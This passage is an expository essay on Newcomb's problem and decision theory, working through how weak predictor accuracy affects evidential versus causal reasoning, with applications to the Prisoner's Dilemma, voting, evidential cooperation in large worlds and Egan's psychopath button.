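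The accuracies in Neal's examples are right for a participant who does not know which category they are in, but one who does may need different figures.

### How many forecasts would reveal a weak predictor

Nobody could build a predictor with an accuracy of exactly 0.770, and Neal allows the real accuracy to differ slightly from the announced figure. An error of one percentage point makes no difference to what V recommends at 0.770, but at 0.501 it could put the predictor on either side of the threshold. It is therefore hard to see how an agent could know that d is just above r.

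Suppose first that the only evidence is a track record, and that the predictor is equally accurate about both choices. The hit rate in a sample of n forecasts varies by chance around the true accuracy. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is about 0.5/√n when the accuracy is near one half. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of two standard errors counts as real, so detecting a difference of size x takes about 1/x² forecasts.

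| True accuracy | Forecasts needed to tell it from 0.5 | Forecasts needed to tell it from 0.5005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5005 | 4,000,000 | no number is enough |
| 0.501 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 0.51 | 10,000 | about 11,100 |
| 0.6 | 100 | about 101 |

The right-hand column is the one that matters for the choice, and its figures are somewhat low for two reasons. First, when the true accuracy is exactly two standard errors from the figure it is compared with, about half of all samples will show a smaller difference than the rule of thumb requires. Second, if the predictor may be better at spotting one choice than the other, the sample must include enough people who make the less common choice. If nine people in ten choose the same way, the required sample rises from four million forecasts to about eleven million.

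Fictional predictors have much shorter records. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on an explanatory website, makes the predictor an alien called Omega and supports its reputation with 67 earlier runs. Two standard errors in a sample of 67 are about 12 percentage points, so such a record can distinguish a predictor from a coin toss only if its hit rate is at least about 62 percent. A record of 67 successes out of 67 would rule out coin-tossing beyond reasonable doubt, but it would provide no information about d if all 67 people had made the same choice.

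### When the accuracy is uncertain

An agent who maximises V does not have to know the accuracy, however. One-boxing's lead under V, dM − K, is linear in d, so being unsure between several values of d has the same effect as being sure of their average. If the agent gives probability P(t) to each type t of predictor, and that type has predictive difference d(t), then

d = Σ P(t) × d(t).

V can favour one-boxing even for an agent who thinks the predictor is almost certainly guessing at random. An agent might be 99.8 percent sure that the predictor tosses a coin and give a 0.2 percent chance that it is perfect. The expected accuracy is then 0.998 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 1 = 0.501. The average d is 0.002, and one-boxing leads by $1,000 under V. The lead would vanish only if the agent's credence in a perfect predictor fell to 0.1 percent, which equals r.

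This agent also learns faster from a track record than one would expect from the table. A perfect predictor is much easier to tell from a coin than a 50.1 percent predictor is, although the two prospects are worth the same under V. Ten correct forecasts in a row would raise the agent's credence that the predictor is perfect from 0.2 percent to about 67 percent. A single mistake would reduce it to zero, and two-boxing would then have the higher V.

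*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) uses a different, counterfactual method to compare the two acts, and similarly finds that the better act depends on the player's prior beliefs. Two-boxing is better if the player does not expect the predictor's additional data to reduce its uncertainty about the choice by enough, while one-boxing is better if the player believes that the data make the predictor nearly omniscient.

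Averaging d over types of predictor assumes that the agent's choice is not evidence about which type they face. Otherwise, P(t) in the formula would need one value given one-boxing and another given two-boxing. The predictor that gives everyone the same forecast shows that this can matter a lot. Suppose the agent knows that it always forecasts the majority's choice, but doesn't know what the majority chooses. They think it equally likely that 90 percent of people one-box and that 90 percent two-box, and they regard themselves as typical. The predictor cannot tell one person from another, so d is zero in both cases, and so is the average. But the agent's own choice is evidence of what most people choose, so the probability of a full box is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. Until the agent learns how most people choose, d is therefore 0.8 for them, and V favours one-boxing by $799,000.

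## The evidential case for acting on weak correlations

If V is the right guide to choice, an agent who is 99.8 percent sure that the predictor is tossing a coin should still take one box. Defenders of evidential decision theory accept this. A small d makes one-boxing less valuable without making the correlation irrelevant.

Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, asks whether people should act only for the sake of what they might bring about, or whether it is motive enough that an act is "highly correlated with something desirable". The formula for V does not require the correlation to be high. Horwich also argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute, so the case for acting on weak correlations must rest on other arguments.

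### Small correlations and small chances

Suppose a ticket costs $1,000 and raises the buyer's chance of winning a million dollars from 49 to 51 percent. That increase is worth $20,000 to anyone who values every dollar equally, so such a person should buy the ticket, and the causal and evidential calculations agree. Now suppose a predictor is 51 percent accurate. One-boxing costs $1,000, and the million is two percentage points more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, so the evidentialist treats this case like the ticket.

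Causal theorists refuse the second trade because one-boxing does not cause the increase. They would refuse it at 99 percent accuracy too, so they are not objecting to the size of the correlation. The comparison is a bigger problem for someone who one-boxes at 99 percent and two-boxes at 51. Few people would dismiss a two-point increase in their chance of a million dollars as too small if they could cause it. Anyone who acts on the evidence at 99 percent therefore needs a reason to ignore it at 51, since one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility at any accuracy above 50.05 percent.

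Leslie made a similar comparison in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991). Two players each choose whether to keep a thousand minutes of freedom from prison, and each gets a million minutes if the other gives up the thousand. If the second player were an actor who tried to copy the first and failed 8 percent of the time, the first would plainly have to take the copying into account. Leslie thinks this would still be true if the actor failed 35 or even 49 percent of the time, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. A replica that matched the player equally often without any causal contact should carry the same weight, a relation Leslie calls "quasi-causation". If the smaller prize were only one minute, an accuracy of 0.5000005 would be enough. Nozick had presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right with probability of only .6, but Leslie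 replies that this is "definitely untrue of me".

But Leslie does not accept every correlation that affects V. If a gene produces both smoking and a disease, a smoker's choice may quasi-cause an identical twin to smoke, but Leslie denies that it quasi-causes the twin to have the disease. Quasi-causation holds between pieces of behaviour with similar causes, but not between behaviour and those causes. Jeffrey's formula does not distinguish between these two kinds of correlation.

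Neal tests the evidential view with a predictor that correctly predicts 20 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers. Its average accuracy is 0.55, well above the threshold, but a one-boxer has an 80 percent chance of getting nothing. Neal wonders whether evidentialists would really leave the thousand behind. V is $200,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, because the probability of the million is 20 percent given one-boxing and 10 percent given two-boxing. A $1,000 ticket that caused the same increase in probability would be a bargain, even though its buyer would probably win nothing.

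### Evidence against known chances

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) defends evidential reasoning with the example of a bet on a fair coin. Betting on heads pays $100 if the coin lands heads, and betting on tails pays $50 if it lands tails, so heads looks like the better bet. Then a reliable informant, Satan in the story, reveals that when the agent bets, the coin lands tails about 99 percent of the time. Given this information, betting on heads is worth about $1 on average, and betting on tails is worth about $49.50.

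Lewis, writing about chance, held that someone with inside information of this kind should follow it even when it conflicts with the known chances. Price argues that this is hard to reconcile with Lewis's causal decision theory. If the agent must bet, the information makes tails 99 percent probable, and the causal calculation can use that figure. But if the agent may also decline to bet, the information only gives the probability of tails *given that they bet*. Lewis's formula excludes probabilities conditional on acts, so it uses the 50 percent chance instead and recommends heads. Price finds it implausible that the option of refusing a free bet should change which bet is best. Lewis set aside foreknowledge of chance events as extraordinary, but Price replies that some of these cases are themselves Newcomb problems.

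The argument also works at rates below 99 percent. With these prizes, tails is the better bet whenever it comes up more than two-thirds of the time. If tails paid $99.80 instead of $50, any rate above about 50.05 percent would be enough.

Price gives only limited support to acting on everyday correlations. He recommends one-boxing in the classic Newcomb problem, where the predictor is almost supernaturally successful, but he agrees with causal theorists about more realistic cases and thinks evidentialists should too. In his view, the relevant probabilities are the ones an agent has while deliberating, which may differ from the correlations an observer would find.

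### Average returns

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Lewis phrased it as the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?", and Ahmed and Price (2011) defend it in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*. According to Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, their argument starts from the premise that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing, and that everyone can see this. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better, so causal decision theory commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

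At 51 percent accuracy, one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000, so the first step is still true. But the taunt is much less effective, because nearly half of the one-boxers have nothing and nearly half of the two-boxers have $1,001,000. If the predictor's accuracy is p, a randomly chosen one-boxer is richer than a randomly chosen two-boxer with probability p², since the one-boxer's opaque box must have been full and the two-boxer's empty.

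| Accuracy (p) | One-boxers' lead in average winnings | Chance that a random one-boxer is richer than a random two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $979,000 | 98% |
| 0.9 | $799,000 | 81% |
| 0.7 | $399,000 | 49% |
| 0.6 | $199,000 | 36% |
| 0.51 | $19,000 | 26% |

If the predictor's accuracy is below about 0.707, a two-boxer paired at random with a one-boxer will usually have more money, and can ask the one-boxer why they aren't rich. The evidentialist can reply that average winnings matter more than how often each side comes out ahead. In most of the pairs where the two-boxer wins, the margin is only $1,000, whereas the margin is $999,000 when the one-boxer wins. Similarly, a casino whose customers win 49 percent of even-money bets can expect to make a profit, even though it loses almost half of the bets.

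The steps of the argument hold at any accuracy above the threshold, but when accuracy is only slightly above it, the argument is much less persuasive to the uncommitted. At 99 percent, the average is close to what the agent will almost certainly receive. Lewis described one-boxers as convinced that they will be millionaires if they take one box and will not be if they take both. At 51 percent, nobody should be convinced of either. The argument then rests on a comparison of averages, and when every player faces the same odds, an act's average return is its V. The $19,000 difference between the averages therefore gives no new reason to one-box to someone who doubts that V should guide a single choice.

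The argument also faces examples in which evidentialists do worse on average. *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, Schwarz's commentary on Arif Ahmed's book-length defence of evidential decision theory, describes one from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 percent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor announces whether the bet will win. V is higher for the Red Sox bet after either announcement, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. People who maximise V therefore lose 70 cents a game on average, while those who always bet on the Yankees gain 70 cents.

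Ahmed and Price reply that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. According to Schwarz, Ahmed holds that what is foreseeable depends on the agent's information, so an agent who has heard "win" can foresee that backing the Red Sox will pay more. Schwarz objects that this definition of "foreseeable" already assumes the evidential method of calculation.

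Arntzenius's example also needs a very accurate predictor. If its announcements are equally reliable whichever bet the agent makes and whether the bet wins or loses, V favours betting on the Red Sox only when the announcements are right more than about 94.6 percent of the time. With a less accurate predictor, evidentialists also bet on the Yankees.

Weatherson gives another example. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "up" or "down". A predictor that has almost certainly foreseen the player's strategy then guesses how the coin landed. After heads, "up" is better on any theory. After tails, V favours "down", which almost certainly brings 44 units of utility. But saying "up" for heads and "down" for tails reveals the coin to the predictor, so a player who does this gets only 40 units after heads. Followers of one causal theory say "up" both times, which tells the predictor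 nothing about the coin, and they get 400 units in half the cases where it lands heads. They average 127 units and the evidentialists 42. If the 400 were below 60, the evidentialists would do better, though that figure doesn't affect the choice after tails, the only one on which the two theories differ. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot consistently rely on average returns, but does not count the example against evidential decision theory itself.

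Causal theorists also reply that one-boxers were offered boxes with more money in them. The dispute is then about which players faced the same choice. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this dispute as a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer who cannot agree on which long run is a fair comparison. Schwarz thinks that each side begs the question when it picks one.

### Other people as predictors

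In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis showed that the dilemma can have the structure of Newcomb's problem. Each player may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other does not take their $1,000. For each player, the other replaces the predictor and is an imperfect replica whose choice the player cannot influence.

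Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff to each player when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. If p is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, whichever choice that is, then

V(cooperating) = p × R + (1 − p) × S

V(defecting) = p × P + (1 − p) × T.

Cooperating has the higher V when

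p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

In a common textbook version of the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the threshold for cooperating is 5/7, or about 71 percent. In Lewis's version, the payoffs are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and the threshold is 1,001,000/2,000,000, which is 0.5005 again. An evidentialist who expects to match the other player 60 percent of the time would cooperate in Lewis's version and defect in the textbook one.

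The textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 differ from Newcomb's in another way. In Lewis's version, whether cooperating is better under V depends only on the difference between the probability that the other player cooperates given that one cooperates and the probability that they cooperate given that one defects. With the textbook payoffs, it also depends on how high those probabilities are. If the other player is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate even given that one defects, no correlation is strong enough to make cooperating better under V.

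Neal explains how one stranger's choice can be evidence about another's. Alice and Sue belong to the same population, and Alice doesn't know what share of it cooperates. Her own choice is one more observation of how such people behave. If her existing knowledge is equivalent to having seen N people choose, then the probability that Sue cooperates is 1/(N + 1) higher given that Alice cooperates than given that she defects. The difference is 0.1 after 9 cases and 0.01 after 99. With Lewis's payoffs, cooperating therefore has the higher V for anyone who has seen fewer than about a thousand cases, even if they don't especially resemble the other player.

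Neal nevertheless thinks Alice should defect. Sue's choice is no more a forecast of Alice's than of any other member's, which makes the case more like an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem in which Neal finds the causal answer especially clear. Neal also points out that cooperators drawn at random from a single population do worse than defectors, by $1,000 on average. They can come out ahead only if there are several groups with different rates of cooperation and people meet members of their own group. Here is an example with two groups of equal size:

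| | Share who cooperate | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60% | $600,000 | $601,000 |
| Second group | 40% | $400,000 | $401,000 |
| Both together | 50% | $520,000 | $481,000 |

Defectors do better within each group, but cooperators do better overall because more of them belong to the first group. Neal considers that advantage irrelevant, since nobody can choose their group. He attributes any remaining sense that defecting is wrong to a moral intuition, which doesn't apply in the puzzle because the players care only about their own money.

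If Alice knows her group, V also recommends defecting, because her choice is then no evidence about Sue. The two theories disagree only if she doesn't know her group. Cooperating is then evidence that she belongs to the more cooperative group, and an evidentialist counts this evidence whether or not it concerns her in particular. Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, adds that two players may share a way of deliberating whose result neither can know before deciding, so the correlation would remain even if they knew their own inclinations.

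### Voting

A correlation too weak to matter with one other person may matter with thousands. Suppose 10,000 people share a voter's politics and outlook, and each is one percentage point more likely to vote given that this voter votes than given that the voter abstains. The expected number of votes is then 101 higher given that the voter votes, counting the voter's own vote and 100 from the others.

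Suppose also that each extra vote has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the result, and that victory is worth $100,000 to the voter. The trip to the polling station is then worth 10 cents on the causal calculation and about $10.10 on the evidential one. A voter for whom the trip costs $5 should stay at home according to U and vote according to V. The same 100 votes could come from ten million people who are each 0.001 percentage points more likely to vote. Leslie uses this sort of multiplication to argue that a very slight tendency spread over several million people can almost guarantee a hundred extra votes.

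Leslie also raises the difficulty that people who resemble the voter in getting out of bed on election day may support the other party. Leslie expects the resemblance to be stronger among supporters of the same party, so that voting still helps on balance. Neal describes a case where voting does not help. A conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, although most conscientious people are conservative, and the voter's decision is evidence only about what other conscientious people will do. Suppose there are 2,000 other conscientious people on the voter's side and 8,000 on the other, each one percentage point more likely to vote if the voter does. The liberal can then expect 21 more votes if the voter votes than if the voter stays at home, including the voter's own, and the conservative can expect 80 more. V is therefore higher for staying at home, even if voting takes no time or effort.

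Neal calls such reasoning bizarre and suspects that evidential arguments for voting seem attractive only because they fit a sense of civic duty. An evidentialist can reply that nobody would find it bizarre for a voter to stay at home if their visible enthusiasm brought four opponents to the polls for every supporter. This reply will persuade only those who already think correlation and causation should count alike.

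Neal's account of Alice and Sue suggests that these correlations arise partly from ignorance, which weakens the objection that nobody knows them well enough to use them. A one-point difference corresponds to having seen only 99 comparable people decide. For a voter who had seen 9,999, the difference would be 0.01 points, and the 100 extra votes would shrink to one. Past elections provide far more than 9,999 cases, but they are an imperfect guide to the next election, and the remaining correlation comes from whatever is new about that election. The assumption of a full percentage point therefore looks high for a well-informed voter.

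Uncertainty about the direction of a correlation weakens the evidential case for acting more than uncertainty about its size does. A voter who thinks +1 and −1 points are equally likely should act as if there were no correlation. Leslie warns that in some situations, such as a proposed revolution against a tyrant, it would be very poor advice to assume that many others will do whatever one does.

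### Cooperation with distant agents

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies this reasoning to agents who could never meet. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many civilisations whose members reason somewhat as humans do but want different things. A person who gives some weight to those civilisations' values gains evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere are giving some weight to human values. Nobody has to check whether the others have cooperated. As Oesterheld explains in *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, X may help Y even if Y can do nothing for X, because this makes it more probable that others in a similar position will help X.

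Later writers call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's reading list, *Overview*, includes work on it up to 2025, though the organisation says the topic is not currently a research priority.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) models this idea as a game. In one example, there are two types of agent, and any other agent is equally likely to be of either type. Each agent can act selfishly, producing 3 units of value for every agent of its own type and none for the other type, or cooperate, producing 2 units for every agent of both types. Treutlein assumes that agents of the same type always choose alike. With only one other agent, an agent can expect 4.5 units from acting selfishly and at most 4 from cooperating, even if the two types' choices match perfectly. With ten others and perfect matching, it can expect 18 units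 from acting selfishly and 22 from cooperating.

These payoffs also show what happens when every correlation is weak. Let s be the increase in the probability that an agent of one's own type cooperates, given that one cooperates oneself, and let d be the same increase for an agent of the other type. With n other agents, cooperating changes one's expected utility by

n × d − n × s/2 − 1.

The 1 is the agent's own sacrifice. The middle term accounts for other agents of the same type, who each produce one unit less for the agent's values if they also cooperate. If s and d are both 0.01, cooperating is better once there are more than 200 other agents. If both are 0.0001, there must be more than 20,000, which is still a tiny number in a universe of the size Oesterheld has in mind.

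More generally, Treutlein finds that when there are enough agents, it does not matter how many are too dissimilar to be correlated with oneself, but the relative strength of the correlations still matters. In the example, d has to be more than half of s. If agents with different values are less than half as responsive as agents who share one's own, cooperating lowers V however many agents there are. Treutlein notes that an agent might well believe something like this, for example because it thinks that agents who share its values are also more likely to share its way of making decisions.

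A large universe can therefore make up for weak correlations, but not for ignorance of their relative strength. A voter could at least survey the neighbours, whereas beliefs about distant civilisations have to come from general views about how minds and values develop. Treutlein also leaves open what each agent would do without a compromise, and whether some agents could do better by forming a smaller group.

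## The causal case for ignoring accuracy

A causal theorist can settle Newcomb's problem without estimating how strongly the agent's choice indicates the predictor's. The opaque box is already full or empty, and the agent knows before choosing that taking both boxes would bring K more in either case. This reasoning does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, so the conclusion is the same at 51 percent as at 99 percent.

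Lewis accepted this consequence and thought it rational to take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be". He also granted that people who decline the thousand are justified in believing that they will probably get their million. A two-boxer who faces a 99 percent accurate predictor takes both boxes while expecting the opaque box to be empty.

Other causal theorists reach the same answer from slightly different starting points. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. The philosopher James Joyce defends two-boxing in a 1999 book. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, cite the book for the reply that causal decision theory makes the best of the agent's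 situation, which includes whether the money is in the box.

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, explain why the argument needs no probabilities. They define an act's actual value as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent performed it. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know the actual value of either act, but knows that two-boxing has the higher one. Expected utility helps people choose when they don't know which act would turn out better, so the agent doesn't need it here.

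As with the student's exam, dominance reasoning fails when the choice can affect the states. In one of Spencer and Wells's examples, an extortionist offers to leave a moviegoer's windshield alone for $10. Whether or not the windshield ends up broken, the moviegoer would rather have kept the $10. Paying is still sensible because it affects whether the windshield gets broken, so the extortionist's reliability matters. If a new windshield costs $1,000, paying is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a broken one by more than one percentage point. This is the evidentialist's condition, d > r, and causal theorists accept it in this case because paying causes the reduction.

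Stalnaker's letter also covers people who are unsure whether a correlation is causal. A smoker thinks two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer equally likely: smoking causes cancer, or a genetic disposition to cancer tends to accompany the kind of temperament that leads people to smoke. Only the first gives the smoker a reason to stop. Similarly, an agent facing the boxes might give a 1 percent probability to the choice influencing the contents and so producing the whole correlation. One-boxing's lead under U would then be 0.01 × dM − K, which is $8,800 at 99 percent accuracy and −$800 at 51 percent. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, a probability of influence slightly above 0.1 percent is enough for U to favour one-boxing. Accuracy therefore drops out only for an agent who is practically certain that the choice has no influence, and Newcomb's problem stipulates that it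 has none.

### Who was offered the million

One-boxers win more on average than two-boxers, but causal theorists reply that the two groups were not offered the same boxes. Lewis says two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, since "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He credits Gibbard and Harper with the moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for irrational choices, then irrational people will do well.

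Lewis's wording suits a very good predictor, but the reply still applies at 51 percent accuracy, even though nearly half of two-boxers then find the million. One-boxers find it 51 percent of the time and two-boxers 49 percent, a difference worth $20,000 on average. Two-boxers also get $1,000 from the other box, so one-boxers end up $19,000 ahead. At 99 percent accuracy, the $20,000 difference grows to $980,000, and taking the other box still adds $1,000. A better predictor increases the inequality between the two groups but doesn't change how much any player could gain by choosing differently. The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, rather than the wealth they have.

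In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells supports the reply with a game called Bluecomb. An observer looks at each player and puts the million in the opaque box if the player seems to have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes much richer, but nobody would credit this to leaving $1,000 behind each time. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers are richer because they tend to have the feature the predictor rewards.

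As Wells notes, the two games differ because players of Bluecomb know their own eye colour. They learn nothing new about the box from their choice, so two-boxing has the higher V there as well. The comparison therefore shows that wealth can be a poor guide to rationality, but not that an agent who lacks such knowledge should ignore what the choice indicates.

Lewis did not think that the causal reply should convert one-boxers either. He argued that they need not even admit that a predictor could reward what *they* consider irrational. Such a predictor would leave the million only when it forecast the choice with the lower V. But whichever choice that was, making it would then be evidence of a million, which would give it the higher V. If the two were tied, the predictor would never leave the million, and two-boxing would have the higher V because of the thousand. Every case leads to a contradiction,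 so no predictor could carry out the policy. Lewis concluded that the two sides were at a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* likewise argues that the dispute over average winnings cannot settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

Lewis's proof assumes a good predictor. A predictor with an accuracy of 0.5003 can, without contradiction, reward one-boxing even though one-boxing has the lower V. One-boxing then raises the probability of the million by 0.06 percentage points, which is worth $600, less than the $1,000 it costs. A predictor can therefore reward the choice with the lower V, but only by too little to make that choice worthwhile.

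### A game with equal opportunities

Wells then describes a game in which every player has the same chance of a good box, but evidentialists still end up poorer. A distributor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The player may take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, so buying always leaves the player $3,000 worse off.

After the distributor fills the box, a predictor forecasts whether the player will buy it, and then sets a light. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the player to take it for free, the light goes on. If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the player to buy, the light stays off. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to decide. The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

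Before looking, both theories favour taking the box for free, which is worth $1,000 on average, while buying it loses $2,000. Looking at the light changes V. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If the player buys, the predictor must have forecast this, and the light could then be on only if the box held the cheque. If the player takes the box for free, there is a one-third chance that it holds the invoice. A similar calculation applies when the light is off:

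| Light | V(buying) | V(taking for free) |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidentialist who looks will therefore buy the box whatever the light shows. The evidentialist foresees this costly choice and so pays $2,000 not to look, then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 a game on average. A causal theorist looks, takes the box for free either way and gains $1,000 a game.

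With these sums, evidentialists do worse than causal theorists only if the predictor is very accurate. Wells checks the calculation at 99 percent, but repeating it for other accuracies shows that buying stops being attractive below about 96.8 percent. Evidentialists then take the box for free after looking, have no reason to pay the fee, and do as well as causal theorists. If the purchase price were lower, they would do worse at lower accuracies too. At 51 percent, an evidentialist who had looked would buy the box for up to about $50, so they would pay a fee of up to that amount not to look. Evidentialists can therefore lose money in games of this kind even when the correlation is weak, though the losses are small.

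Evidentialists can object that a player who could commit to a plan beforehand would not lose, since the plan of looking and then taking the box for free has the highest V. Wells replies that causal theorists do better without having to commit. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, raise a different objection, citing Arif Ahmed. The two players don't face the same decision problem, even though their boxes are equally good, because they have different beliefs about what they will do later.

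### Paying for better news

In a 1972 letter, Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would treat the fact that an act is evidence of something good as a reason to perform it. Lewis later used the same image when he accused evidential decision theory of recommending a useless policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the accusation, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves it. People still disagree about the right choice in that problem, and some theories recommend one-boxing without treating good news as valuable.

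They offer another case, in which John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light, red for tails and green for heads, that matches the coin 90 percent of the time. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red. He now sees a red light.

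If John doesn't pay, he should be 90 percent sure that the coin landed tails. If he does pay, that is evidence that he would also have paid in an earlier round, in which case the light he now sees may be red only because he rigged it. Isaacs and Levinstein change the lights slightly so that no two rounds look the same to him, and calculate that his probability of torture given that he pays is about 86.7 percent. Paying doesn't affect the coin, and people who pay face torture exactly as often as people who don't.

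The difference is only about 3.3 percentage points, but even if John ends up paying twice, V is higher for paying as long as avoiding torture is worth more than about $60 to him. V is higher for one-boxing at 51 percent accuracy for the same reason, because a small correlation is multiplied by a large prize. Here, though, average results favour the causal theorist, since payers have less money and no better prospects.

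Isaacs and Levinstein note that Ahmed reserves the term "ostrich-like" for manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and that evidential decision theory doesn't recommend this. John's payment is hard to defend whatever one calls it. But the case is weaker as an argument about Newcomb's problem, because John's payment makes his evidence less informative, while one-boxing doesn't affect the forecast's reliability.

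### The impersonal problem

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because philosophers have not considered the problem concretely. He argues that taking both boxes is right in a situation that could really arise, where the predictor sorts people by a few ordinary attributes, but he makes an exception for a predictor that simulates the participant's thoughts. To make two-boxing more convincing, he introduces an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the contents of the box do not depend on a forecast about the particular participant. He intends it to connect the standard problem to everyday decisions, where people readily reason causally.

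The following example has the same feature, though the details are not Neal's. Before a session, the organisers ask one person from the same population as the participants to choose. If that person takes one box, the organisers put $1 million in every participant's opaque box. A participant who knows as much about the population as if they had seen nine people choose will think a full box ten percentage points more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. V then favours one-boxing by $99,000. But nobody has tried to predict what any participant will do, and every opaque box contains the same amount, so every two-boxer will leave with exactly $1,000 more than every one-boxer.

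Many people will find two-boxing more obviously right here than in the standard problem. Those who do need to explain why a personal forecast should change their answer. A personal forecast may make their choice better evidence about the box, but it gives them no more influence over the contents. Someone who one-boxes in the standard problem only because of the size of d can't explain the difference, since d can be just as large in the impersonal case.

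The comparison can also support one-boxing. Leslie, who thinks that one person's decision to vote can be a reason to expect thousands of similar votes, already accepts correlations that involve no personal forecast. An evidentialist who accepts such correlations can take one box in both cases. Neal's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who are undecided about the standard problem but have firm causal intuitions about the impersonal one.

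### When neither act dominates

The predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the causal comparison only because two-boxing is better by the same amount whether the box is full or empty. In problems where the better act depends on the state of the world, it is harder to ignore what the choice reveals about that state.

*Egan and Agents* quotes a well-known example that the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live without them, but he would much rather live with psychopaths than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan concludes that pressing it would be irrational for Paul. *Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly support this answer.

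Egan gives no numbers. Suppose that pressing gains 10 units of utility if the agent is not a psychopath and loses 90 if they are, while not pressing is worth 0. The agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that they are a psychopath, but a 15 percent chance given that they press. Then

U(press) = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = +5

V(press) = 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5.

The causal calculation favours pressing the button and the evidential one favours leaving it alone. The correlation is much weaker than in Egan's story, since only 15 percent of the people who press would be psychopaths. The calculations still conflict because V(press) is negative whenever the probability of being a psychopath given pressing is above 10 percent.

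A common causal reply is that 5 percent is only the agent's probability at the start of deliberation. Schwarz denies that causal decision theory tells a rational agent to press. As the agent becomes more inclined to do so, they gain evidence that they are a psychopath, and they should end up undecided. To see how this works, suppose that the probability of being a psychopath is 2.5 percent given *not* pressing. An agent who starts at 5 percent must then think there is a 20 percent chance that they will press. As that chance rises, U(press) falls:

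| Agent's probability of pressing | Probability of being a psychopath | U(press) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | +5 |
| 40% | 7.5% | +2.5 |
| 60% | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 12.5% | −2.5 |

The agent settles at 60 percent, where pressing and not pressing are equally good. The strength of the correlation matters to causal theorists who reason this way. If the probability of being a psychopath given pressing were only 8 percent, the agent could become certain of pressing and still expect to gain 2 units. Above 10 percent, V(press) is negative, and becoming certain of pressing would give the agent a reason not to press. In Newcomb's problem, the same revision doesn't affect the choice, because two-boxing is better by K however likely the box is to be full.

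This reply doesn't firmly recommend pressing, but it doesn't fully match Egan's view either, since an indifferent agent may still press. Other defenders question whether the button adds anything to the debate. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if ordinary Newcomb cases don't refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also argues that the button is not a counterexample, given what causal theorists already accept about Newcomb problems.

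### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a case in which causal theorists choose a purchase that loses money on average, though they could buy nothing. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and the buyer cannot randomise unpredictably.

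Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains money only if the seller was wrong, so

V(buying a box) = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

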